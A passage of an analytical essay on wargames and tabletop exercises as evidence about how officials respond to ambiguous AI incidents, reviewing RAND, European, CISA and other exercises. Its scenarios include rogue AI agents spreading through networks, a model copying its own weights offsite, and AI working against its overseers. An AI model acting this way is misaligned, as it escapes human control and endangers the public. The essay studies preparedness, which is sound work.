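# Wargames and simulations as evidence about responses to ambiguous AI incidents

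## What are ambiguous AI incidents, and which exercises study them?

An ambiguous AI incident is an event involving an artificial intelligence system in which the people who must respond do not yet know what happened, who was behind it or how serious it is. For example, a power grid might fail while AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) are helping to run it, and somebody would have to decide within hours whether to call an engineer, the police or the head of government. Few decisions of this kind are publicly documented, so governments, AI companies and researchers run exercises that place people, and lately language models, in an invented incident and record what the players do. These exercises have many names, including wargame, tabletop exercise and simulation, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

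### Three separate doubts

Suppose a hospital group's scheduling agent cancels four hundred operations overnight. Everyone knows whose agent it is and can count the cancellations, but nobody knows the cause. It could be a software fault, a malicious instruction from the one engineer with access, or the agent's pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it.

The right response to an incident depends on whether it is accidental or adversarial. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws this distinction for extreme cases of "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. In adversarial cases, an AI intentionally works against its overseers. For accidents, the paper recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops built for a quick reset, like trading halts in financial markets. For adversarial incidents, it recommends escalating measures that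 officials authorise deliberately and don't relax until the threat has been removed. A quick reset would be a serious mistake in these cases because a contained system may have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere. Gruetzemacher considers verification crucial and very challenging but leaves it outside the framework, and holds that the response should work even where verification works badly. That is hard to reconcile with assigning different measures to the two kinds of incident.

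Suppose that an AI agent has shut down the pumps of a regional water company, and investigators have recovered its instructions. They know the agent did what it was told, but not who gave the orders. Anybody can download the model, and the orders came through rented servers in three countries, so they could have come from a foreign intelligence service or a student. A government that guesses wrong may threaten the wrong country. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players in exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected.

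An incident's seriousness can be unclear even when other questions about it are settled. Suppose a laboratory discovers that one of its models, without being instructed to, copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server that has since gone offline. This may be a national emergency if the copy is running somewhere, but only a problem for the company if the copy is lost. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work. It puts isolated incidents in deployed systems at level 2 and a consistent pattern across several deployments at level 3. On a scale like this, an incident's level can depend on what other companies later find in their own logs.

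Attribution means deciding who or what caused an incident. When the incident involves AI, investigators must also determine whether the system acted on someone's orders, by accident or on its own.

### Ambiguous and sub-threshold

A sub-threshold incident is one too small or too unclear to trigger an established emergency or military response. An incident can be sub-threshold without being ambiguous, or the reverse, because the threshold depends on an institution's rules and ambiguity depends on what people know. If a fraudster confesses to having cloned a grandson's voice to rob a pensioner, the AI incident is unambiguous, but no national crisis centre will open for it. The RAND scenario begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody in the scenario knows who did it, but no government would treat it as routine. The copied weights are both ambiguous and, for now,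 sub-threshold.

For AI incidents, the threshold for an emergency is often undefined. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that during the exercises, senior officials in three countries spent time debating what they were facing because they had no triggers agreed beforehand. A group of players may therefore hold back for at least two reasons. They may doubt the facts, or they may accept the facts but have no rule for when those facts amount to an emergency.

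### Why there is so little real data

Ambiguous AI incidents have so far been rare and hard to observe, so there is little evidence of how people respond to them. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, recommend wargames to political scientists for studying events that are rare or hard to observe. Research on cyberattacks, the closest comparison, has the same problem. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, point out that few wars have involved the open use of cyber weapons, and that public lists of attacks are skewed because amateur attacks with readily available tools come to light more easily than sophisticated state operations. The events also weren't recorded for analysis, so researchers who turn them into a data set have to choose what counts, which introduces their own biases. The skew is probably worse for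 ambiguous incidents, because a company or ministry has little reason to publish an episode that it never managed to explain.

Smith and colleagues at RAND give another reason to rehearse, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that performs every intellectual task at least as well as a human. They argue that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so uncertain in form, that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They think policy is more likely to evolve in response to crises and particular incidents. A government can still prepare plans and capabilities beforehand, and exercises help to show which ones it lacks. The claim about crises is a judgement about how governments behave, supported by argument rather than data, but the case for contingency plans holds even if that judgement is sometimes wrong.

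Real-world data on AI incidents may become less scarce. RAND (2026) warns that damaging incidents may become persistent, and in 2026 some AI agents left their test environments. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, a review of the article by Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, advises scholars not to use wargames for questions that readily available real-world data can answer. By that rule, researchers should rely less on exercises as the record of incidents grows, at least if the record includes how people reached their decisions as well as what the AI system did.

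### The family of methods

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues define a wargame, in the strict sense, by four features: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that bound their play, and outcomes that follow from their choices. The definition does not require war. As Tecott notes, it would cover a game about a natural disaster or economic cooperation, and it excludes computer simulations and surveys. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the three authors, has since told the Hoover Institution, where she directs the wargaming programme, that this "beautiful academic definition" does not match what people have historically called wargames, which include board games, video games and discussions around a table.

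In the Sigma games of 1964, which were professional wargaming at its most elaborate, the US government played through a war in Vietnam. The players included the director of the CIA and the air force chief of staff. A control group of regional and military experts handled adjudication, which means deciding what follows in the game from the players' choices, such as how well the bombing worked and how public opinion moved. In other games an umpire adjudicates with dice. Note-takers recorded the Sigma players' words verbatim. Most later games have left only an after-action report written for the organisation that paid for the game, and Schneider observes that these reports tend to leave out embarrassing remarks.

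In a tabletop exercise, a lighter format, players in assigned roles discuss how they would respond to a scenario while a facilitator keeps the discussion on course. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, guidance from the US disaster agency, distinguishes a basic form, in which the scenario stays constant, from an advanced one, in which the facilitator changes it by giving players prepared messages called injects, such as written notes or simulated telephone calls. In the RAND format, ten to sixteen people, many of them playing members of the National Security Council, meet for two hours and play two turns, each a round of briefing, discussion and decision. Nobody fully adjudicates the players' decisions, because the organisers have written the second turn in advance. Some players are serving officials. Others are stand-in players, meaning students, analysts or former officials in roles that someone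 else would hold in a real incident. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts condense the notes into an after-action report.

Tabletops can be larger, and they can contribute to playbooks as well as reports. In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a four-hour tabletop in which more than 50 experts from government and industry worked through an attack on an AI-enabled system. CISA's playbook for sharing information about AI incidents drew on about 150 specialists who took part in two of the agency's tabletops.

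Teachers run similar exercises with students. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes the classroom form, in which instructors give every group the same prompts, and small teams work out their responses separately and submit them aloud or through a digital system. The instructor controls the course of events, and the teams' answers are the record of the exercise. Some classroom simulations have enough rules and consequences to count as wargames in the strict sense, but according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), most teaching games are closer to tabletops.

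A run is one complete playing of an exercise by one group. Any of these exercises can be repeated with the same scenario and different players, as RAND did in its four runs of a cyberattack scenario, with small changes between them. The same staff usually guide each run and compare notes afterwards. Repeated runs show how much answers differ between groups, but not why, because the organisers have not varied anything on purpose.

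In a comparative wargame, also called an experimental wargame, the organisers must assign players to groups at random, change one feature between the groups, hold everything else constant and play repeatedly (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023, *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*). Schneider's International Crisis Wargame, with 580 players in about 115 teams over three years, varied the scenario to see how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems affect decisions about nuclear weapons. A script replaced the adjudicator, so the second round was the same whatever a team did in the first. This made the teams comparable but, as Reddie and colleagues remark, muted the consequences of their choices. The game is therefore weak on the fourth part of the definition that Schneider helped to write. It is much better documented than most games, because she published the design and the data so that others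 could replicate the work.

*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a comparative tabletop exercise about an AI-enabled influence campaign. It opens with an ambiguous trigger, and later injects bring an apparent confirmation and then pressure to react. Participants in one condition analyse each incident separately, those in another begin by asking who is responsible, and those in a third use the paper's own framework. The proposed measures include a count of premature attributions, which is especially relevant to the study of ambiguity.

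The newest type of exercise replaces human players with large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text, which make the decisions of a player or a whole team. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human and LLM players in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China in 2026. The human players received a briefing and made two moves, and in the first they set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. Each team drew at random one of four combinations of high or low AI accuracy and high or low crew training. A simulation with only LLM players needs little adjudication if the moves follow a script, and researchers can keep all of the model's output. It is not a wargame by Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' definition, which requires human players.

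### Exploring, testing and training

Goldblum and Reddie name three uses for wargames: teaching, exploration and analysis. They define analysis as collecting data to answer a specific question. They complain that people often confuse exploration with analysis and draw general conclusions from a single game.

Suppose that in an exercise, one group of former ministers facing a cyberattack of unknown origin votes to shut down every large data centre in the country. The exercise is useful for exploring the problem, because the group may have discovered that it did not know who has the legal power to give such an order, or which hospitals depend on the data centres. RAND uses its exercises to collect findings of this sort, namely which judgements the players tried to make, and which capabilities and plans they wished they had. The exercise provides very little evidence on whether doubt about the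 culprit makes ministers act drastically, because no comparable group faced the same attack with the culprit known. For training, the vote itself hardly matters, as long as the ministers would do better next time.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues are cautious even about testing with wargames, which they consider better for explaining outcomes than for predicting them. Tecott finds this too modest. She argues that researchers who know what causes a behaviour can say something about how probable it is elsewhere, and that a well-designed game repeated many times should shift their estimates. She agrees that nobody should predict a crisis from one game.

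Training games are judged by their effect on players, so they can succeed without producing any findings. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, attribute the power of games to the way they change the people who play them, "for good or ill". Tecott notes that a designer who wants players to leave with a healthier fear of nuclear escalation might build a very different game from a scholar who wants to measure how cyberattacks affect the risk of nuclear use. Many organisers want both to train players and to learn from them. Smith and colleagues present their runs as exploration, while RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that hundreds of such simulations are meant to prepare policymakers and others for disruption by advanced AI. Combining these aims is reasonable, but a scenario written to alarm officials is a poor way to measure how readily they become alarmed.

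### Four kinds of validity

An exercise has construct validity if it contains what it is meant to study. If players are invited to a "rogue AI exercise", they will suspect a rogue AI from the start, and their actions will be weak evidence of how people respond when the cause is unknown.

Internal validity concerns cause and effect inside the exercise. Suppose groups told that an attack may have been an accident choose milder responses than groups told nothing of the kind. If the first groups consisted of diplomats and the second of army officers, the difference may come from the players' backgrounds instead of what they were told. The standard protection is to assign players to groups at random.

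A result has external validity if it holds for other people, settings and events, especially real ones. American officials who respond calmly to a fault in a hospital's AI system might not respond calmly to a fault in a missile warning system, and officials in other countries might respond differently to both. Tecott worries in particular that players may behave differently if a different storyline leads them into the crisis.

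Ecological validity is how closely the conditions and behaviour in an exercise resemble those of real decisions. In a tabletop on a runaway AI agent, an expert briefs the players and answers their questions, and the exercise ends after two hours. Real officials might wait days for an answer and sleep little in the meantime. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* notes that the term comes up whenever researchers become concerned about the limits of laboratory experiments. The term makes it easy to confuse realistic conditions with realistic behaviour, since people in a convincing situation room may not behave as they would in a real one.

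Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue for wargames on the grounds of ecological validity, which they define in terms of behaviour. They give four reasons why wargames have more of it than other methods: games immerse their subjects more deeply, elite players resemble real decision-makers more than the usual survey respondents do, players interact as real decision-makers would, and they face the consequences of their own decisions. Tecott accepts that wargames may be more realistic than survey experiments, but replies that this doesn't make them realistic enough to support claims about the real world. When the real stakes are the destruction of cities, it is still a leap to assume that players think as policymakers would under such stress.

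Her objection seems right, and the four reasons do not answer it. Each describes the conditions of play, but none measures how closely behaviour in a game matches behaviour outside it. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues say themselves that their propositions need testing. The direct test would compare players' choices with real decisions in similar incidents, but researchers turn to wargames because data on those decisions are scarce.

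Reddie and colleagues describe a "trilemma" in which designers must trade off realism, engaging play and usefulness for analysis. Replacing a scripted opponent with a live one makes a crisis more lifelike and the players' choices more consequential, but no two groups then face quite the same crisis, so their responses are harder to compare.

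## What have officials and experts done in exercises about AI incidents?

RAND chose to make its "Day After AGI" exercises easy to repeat. They last two hours and require no preparation, so the organisers can put the same crisis to many groups. In an early account of the series, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 people per run. He describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

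The scenarios are usually set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that politics, technology and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today unless told otherwise. In the standard format, the facilitator plays the National Security Adviser and convenes the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on security. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate the person who holds it. They discuss what the incident means, consider courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared, and make a recommendation to the president.

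### Robot Insurgency, with the attacker unknown

Of RAND's published scenarios, Robot Insurgency deals most directly with an ambiguous incident. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with fifty players in total. About a third of the players were current or former officials.

The players first learn of a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and the fictional intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Several countries are suspected. The players must advise the president on how to act while the attacker is unknown, how to respond to the damage, and how to prevent another attack.

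Their preferred response depended on whom they suspected. Smith and colleagues report three main cases:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
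| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Necessary partner |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The response to China clearly conflicts with the other two, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to help secure the world's networks. But the responses to terrorists and to a rogue agent overlap a good deal, because both need China's cooperation. The players therefore most needed to know whether China had carried out the attack.

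The possible mistakes would also do unequal harm. Wrongly blaming China could start a war and would lose Washington the partner it may need most, while wrongly clearing China would mean losing time and sharing information with the attacker. Smith and colleagues do not say how players weighed these errors, though a group's willingness to act before it knows who is responsible presumably depends on which error it fears more.

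Players also looked for steps they could take whatever the cause, which the RAND team calls "no-regret" responses. They wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government could still regret these steps if the attack turned out to be over. Isolating a data centre also cuts off whoever relies on it, and the players themselves asked for estimates of the economic and social damage from emergency measures.

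Nobody in the exercise knew whether more attacks would follow, and all four groups worried that they would. Players said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive.

Doubt had nearly the opposite effect in a set of games about cyberattacks, described in a report that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished. Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. One remark in the report describes the difficulty as having to "hurry up and wait", stalling for time while still doing something forceful. The two findings can both be true, since not knowing who attacked is a reason to wait and expecting another attack is a reason not to. An ambiguous incident may well raise both doubts, and neither set of games establishes which would have more influence.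 The RAND finding also rests on what players said would sway them, and Smith and colleagues do not show that the groups most worried about a second attack recommended harsher action.

Some of what the players wanted to do may not have been possible. All four groups considered shutting down vulnerable machines but questioned whether the government could do it on a large scale. They had no inventory of the robots and vehicles in use, many of which were made by foreign companies. A shutdown switch might also fail once an attacker controlled the machine, so some players wanted switches physically built in. When they discussed which infrastructure to take offline, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, but wanted much more detail on what was most at risk. These findings are useful and don't depend much on the number of runs, because a single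 exercise can show that officials lack a list of the machines they would need to shut down.

### Robot Insurgency, after the attribution

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. The incident is still ambiguous because the agents do not communicate and nobody knows their motives. The players had to guess at the agents' goals before recommending anything. They asked for a better understanding of the psychology of a rogue AI and wanted a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional.

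All four groups wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players also saw value in capturing copies of the model for analysis, which is hard to do while also destroying the machines it runs on.

Every group considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and players wanted officials to set up a back channel to Beijing before any crisis. But they also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. So attributing the emergency to an AI agent gave players a reason to cooperate with a government they still regarded as a threat.

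Two groups discussed the public's response, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought an attack on this scale might call for a kind of civil defence, in which citizens destroy machines that could harm them. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck systems the government needed to end the crisis. Players in one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would struggle to coordinate any public response.

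At the end of the turn, the facilitator asks players to reassess the advice they gave when they didn't know who the attacker was. The answers could be very informative about ambiguous incidents because they might show which early decisions people come to regret. Smith and colleagues do not report who changed their mind or about what.

Comparing the two turns would not isolate the effect of attribution either, because the damage also gets much worse between them. RAND planned further runs in which players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack rapidly. If nothing else in the scenario changed, these runs would come closer to showing whether better attribution changes players' decisions or only their confidence in them.

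### Officials who debated whether they faced a crisis

The closest published cases to a sub-threshold incident are three exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. They began with something much less clearly serious than twenty-six deaths in one city. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of the Cabinet.

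In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The scenario leaves little doubt about the kind of attacker or the tool, and the police and the victim's security staff would normally handle a single attack. The officials had to decide at what pace and scale such attacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis.

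Shamir and colleagues see the time participants spent on this question as time taken from the response, and as a reason for governments to agree on triggers in advance. That is only partly convincing, because deciding that a wave of attacks is routine is itself a response, and may be the correct one. A trigger agreed in advance would save time if the incident resembled what its drafters expected, but AI incidents may not. However, the exercise probably makes the problem look easier than it is, because somebody had already convened the Cabinet. In a real incident, an official in a cybersecurity agency would have to decide much earlier whether the pattern was worth a minister's attention.

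Besides the missing threshold, politics made it hard to act against FlowGPT's developer. Doing so meant admitting a failure of governance and turning on a company that the state regarded as a strategic asset. A minister who argued that the attacks were routine might have had no definition of a crisis, or good political reasons not to look for one. It would be hard to tell which from the debate alone. The same ambiguity could easily arise outside the exercise, because governments fund AI companies.

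Officials also had no reliable way to judge how dangerous the model was. They depended on the developer's voluntary risk assessments, which might be biased, and saw public funding and procurement as possible leverage to get more information. In the second turn, the organisers removed most of that leverage by introducing an equally capable rival model with few safety constraints. Anyone could download this open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer contain the problem.

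To protect vulnerable systems, some of the officials wanted to restrict access to the AI model, and others wanted to simulate attacks on critical systems to find the weak points. The officials had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were, so they could not decide which to protect first. They thought specific advice to the people and organisations most at risk would be more useful than a broad public warning or silence. They also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. They considered international negotiation necessary, but it was too slow for the crisis in the scenario.

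The players' discussions differed markedly from those in Robot Insurgency. The American groups asked who had attacked them, while the European groups asked whether the attacks were serious enough to justify their involvement. The scenarios withheld different facts, and each group spent its time on what it had not been told, so the contrast is not evidence that American and European officials differ.

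### Doubts about claims, protests and pandemics

An incident can also be ambiguous because it involves a claim that nobody in government can check. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about two such claims. Players first learn that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company reports crossing a threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks for government support.

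The players had to judge whether either claim was believable, and then whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant cutting short usual government procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety would have given up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

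Better evidence might not have produced agreement in Two Moonshots, because two players could accept the same technical assessment of the company's system and still differ on whether China or the technology was the greater danger. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players said their answer would change with the culprit, whose identity an investigation could establish. Girven describes technical and geopolitical uncertainty as weighing together on the Two Moonshots players, and the published findings do not show how much of their disagreement came from each.

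RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a game run seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. Players faced unrest over job losses and the safety of AI, which China was exploiting through a coordinated influence campaign that later escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The AI system itself was not the suspect. Protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack became hard to separate, and the players, who included former officials, academics and law students, struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and what to do about it.

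This attribution problem differs from the one in Los Angeles because a protester with a real grievance may be repeating a message that a foreign government has spread, so the unrest may not be simply "domestic" or "foreign". Mistakes are serious because a government that treats its critics as foreign agents may confirm their distrust. State and local officials might encounter the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the systems involved. The RAND researchers recommend rapid attribution and closer coordination, but neither would change the fact that some of the unrest is genuine.

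One of their conclusions goes further than the method allows. They report that players found that hostile narratives succeed because the targeted people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the narratives are convincing. The games included no public, so they could not test why a narrative succeeds or fails. The players may be right, and they may know a lot about public opinion, but this is an expert opinion expressed during a game.

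When a scenario tells players the cause of an incident, they turn to other problems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also debated whether AI fundamentally changed biological threats or only made existing ones worse, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. Their priorities are some evidence that players in other scenarios demand attribution because those scenarios leave the cause open, although a pandemic and a cyberattack differ in many other ways.

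RAND's synthesis on the loss of social, economic and technical control pools a much larger number of runs, covering 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026. The five scenarios included a surprise cyberattack, the politics of energy in Korea and one called Business and Civil Society. The purpose was to identify the issues, capabilities and plans that players considered necessary in a period when control might collapse. Pooling is a reasonable way to find needs that arise in many kinds of crisis, but it is poorly suited to finding out what people do when the cause of one crisis is unclear, because a surprise cyberattack and a dispute over Korean energy present players with different doubts and options.

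The totals can't simply be added together to get a larger sample. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, and one of its two scenarios is Business and Civil Society. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. The dates and scenarios overlap, so some games may appear in more than one synthesis, and adding 26, 26 and 17 to get 69 independent games would probably count some of them twice.

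In the economic games, players repeatedly worried about companies that might become powerful enough to resist oversight. The report on those games recommends that governments build the capacity to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on what companies report. The European officials wanted the same capacity when they faced FlowGPT. Players raised the same concern in an economic crisis and in a wave of cyberattacks, which gives it a little more weight than if it had come from repeated runs of one scenario, though RAND designed both sets of games.

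### Exercises by other organisations

In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, ran a simulation in Washington that comes close to the case of an unexplained event inside a laboratory. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote the warning levels for loss of control, hosted it with Jennifer Tang. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a company developing advanced AI. They later learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI.

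Unlike the Principals Committee in RAND's exercises, this group included people playing foreign governments, including China's, as well as people playing the CIA and the State Department. This design can show how one side's defensive measures look to the other. For example, a Chinese team might think that an American team is preparing an attack if it disconnects networks and says nothing. The players discussed how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the system and what the law allowed. The Institute did not publish any of their decisions, so it is unclear whether the two sides misread each other.

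One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. The Institute concluded that existing models of crisis response may not be able to handle the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. This may well be true, but showing it would require some account of what the players tried and where it failed, which an attendee's testimony doesn't quite provide.

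In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to CyberScoop, it had three modules and drew experts from 15 companies and several foreign cyberdefence agencies. Part of their task was to decide what counts as an AI incident. An attacker might compromise an AI system directly, or the threat might be to another system that an AI had created.

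The agency did not disclose the simulated incident at the time. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes this as standard practice for tabletops. Clayton Romans, the official who spoke to Axios, said only that the scenario explored threats the agency was already seeing. The first scenario is now public on the agency's page for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise. The exercise aimed to assess and improve information sharing and response plans in government and industry. Those aims did not depend much on whether players correctly identified an attacker, and the exercise provides little evidence about how doubt affected their decisions.

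France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, designed a more deliberately puzzling exercise for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The targets include an airport and a financial company, and one line of attack poisons the data used to train an AI system. The facilitators' briefing, *AI & Cyber* (2025), which players are not supposed to see, describes attackers who get into position during a concealed phase, then opportunistic attackers, and finally a state-backed one. A player who correctly blames opportunists for the early damage could therefore be wrong about what comes next. The other scenarios tend to have only one hidden culprit, whereas a real investigator may have to distinguish between two attackers who know nothing of each other.

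Players who know that they are at war discuss different matters. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a US Army exercise with executives from 14 technology companies, set during a crisis in the Pacific in 2027. In the scenario, an adversary uses AI to launch repeated waves of cyberattacks that adapt to the Army's defences faster than people can respond. The exercise was run as a seminar, in which the executives offered suggestions and officers questioned them. Afterwards, the head of Army Cyber Command wanted a policy on how much autonomy to give defensive AI agents as the danger grows.

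Such a policy is harder to apply to an ambiguous incident. An AI defender that acts without waiting for a person may be valuable against a known enemy, but dangerous if the apparent attack is a software fault or involves another government's systems. An exercise that removes this doubt is therefore likely to make autonomy look more attractive. The Army may have good reasons to prepare for open war, but the lesson does not directly apply to incidents that officials don't yet understand.

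The largest recent exercise in the field, NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, dealt mostly with conventional cyberattacks, and the dangers of AI were peripheral. About 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 34 countries took part over seven days, ending in early December. *‘There is real pressure’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Irish teams defended digital versions of their own country's systems against an unnamed enemy, while alarmist headlines and misinformation kept arriving. The exercise produced a record that the AI tabletops lack. A map showed which countries had lost control of their virtual power grids and which still had power, so observers could see how long a team took to recover. One of the two Irish teams lost its grid for perhaps 10 or 15 minutes.

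### What recurs, and what the reports leave out

In most of these exercises, players wanted a fact they didn't have, such as who had attacked Los Angeles, whether a company's claim of AGI was true, how dangerous FlowGPT was, or whether unrest had foreign backing. Often, a private company had the information or expertise that would have helped. Governments also depended on companies to shut down machines, and players often found that there was no plan for asking them.

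These agreements carry some weight because they come from different scenarios and organisers, but they are weaker evidence of behaviour. RAND's notetakers listened for capabilities and plans that players wished they had, so it is unsurprising that the findings list them. Players can also wish for better attribution without having to wait for it, whereas a real government would have to decide how long to wait while people were at risk.

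The accounts rarely include counts of decisions. Smith and colleagues do report how many groups raised certain subjects: all four wanted cooperation with China, two discussed the public, and one worried about compromised communications. But they do not report how many groups thought China the most likely attacker in the first turn, how many recommended military action, or how many players dissented. Every group may have held back until it learned the cause, or one may have recommended moving against China. Those outcomes would support very different conclusions about responses to ambiguous incidents.

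The data needed for such counts probably exist. Girven writes that each run adds data in the form of discussions, decisions and moments of hesitation, and by 2026 RAND's notetakers were using a standard template. For the economic games, an internal AI tool synthesised the notes before people reviewed the results. Such a synthesis is good at finding what most groups said but can easily miss a single group that did something alarming. A short table of each group's leading suspect, its recommendation and any later change of mind would be more useful to other researchers than another list of capabilities, and it need not identify any player.

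Many runs have no published findings that outsiders can examine. RAND says it has held hundreds of these simulations, but the seven Infinite Potential reports discussed here cover at most 96. AI companies have published even less about their own exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, relaying an Axios report, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and others as privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages financial services, communications or power supplies. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of potential scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable. The scenarios reportedly include how to educate Congress after a major incident, but there is no public account of what the companies' staff decided to do in the hours before Congress would hear of it.

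## Do controlled wargames show that machines or doubt about intent change the response?

More than one thing changed between the two turns of Robot Insurgency, so the game could not isolate the effect of attribution. Comparative wargames can isolate such an effect because the organisers change only one fact between versions and assign players to them at random.

### How the comparison works

Erik Lin-Greenberg, one of the three political scientists behind the four-part definition of a wargame, has used wargames to study drones. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) describes a design in which some teams play a standard scenario (the control games) while others play an altered one (the treatment games) at about the same time. This prevents a news event from reaching only one group, as it might if the control games were in March and the treatment games in June.

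Some organisers introduce the variation between rounds instead, so every team sees both versions in the same order. By the second round, a team has argued, taken a position and perhaps grown tired, and it is hard to tell the effects of those changes from the effect of the new fact.

Lin-Greenberg counts each team, not each player, as one observation. This is the right choice because four people who have spent half an hour persuading each other don't give independent answers, but it reduces his 28 players to seven data points. His teams also respond to a script, so an umpire can't tilt the outcome towards the result the researcher expects.

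Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, name iteration, control and generalisability as the priorities of experimental wargaming. Iteration and control help to establish whether changing a fact in the scenario affected the players' decisions. They help much less with generalisability, because running the same game a hundred times with American officers doesn't show how other people would respond.

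### A drone or a crew of four

Lin-Greenberg held his games at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017. The players all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander. The states in the crisis were fictional so that officers could take part without revealing classified information. In the scenario, Katunia, which has a territorial dispute with the American ally Dakastan, shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane with a missile in Dakastani airspace. The wreckage falls in Katunian territory. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed MC-12 and the four people aboard had died.

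All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The final paper reports the same count as Lin-Greenberg's early account, *Game of Drones* (2019). But in the early account no drone team took steps to recover the wreckage, while in the final paper one would have sent a mission if it was easy.

Note-takers recorded the discussions, and Lin-Greenberg searched the records for the considerations that his theory predicted:

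| What the team recommended or discussed | Drone teams (of 4) | Crewed-aircraft teams (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
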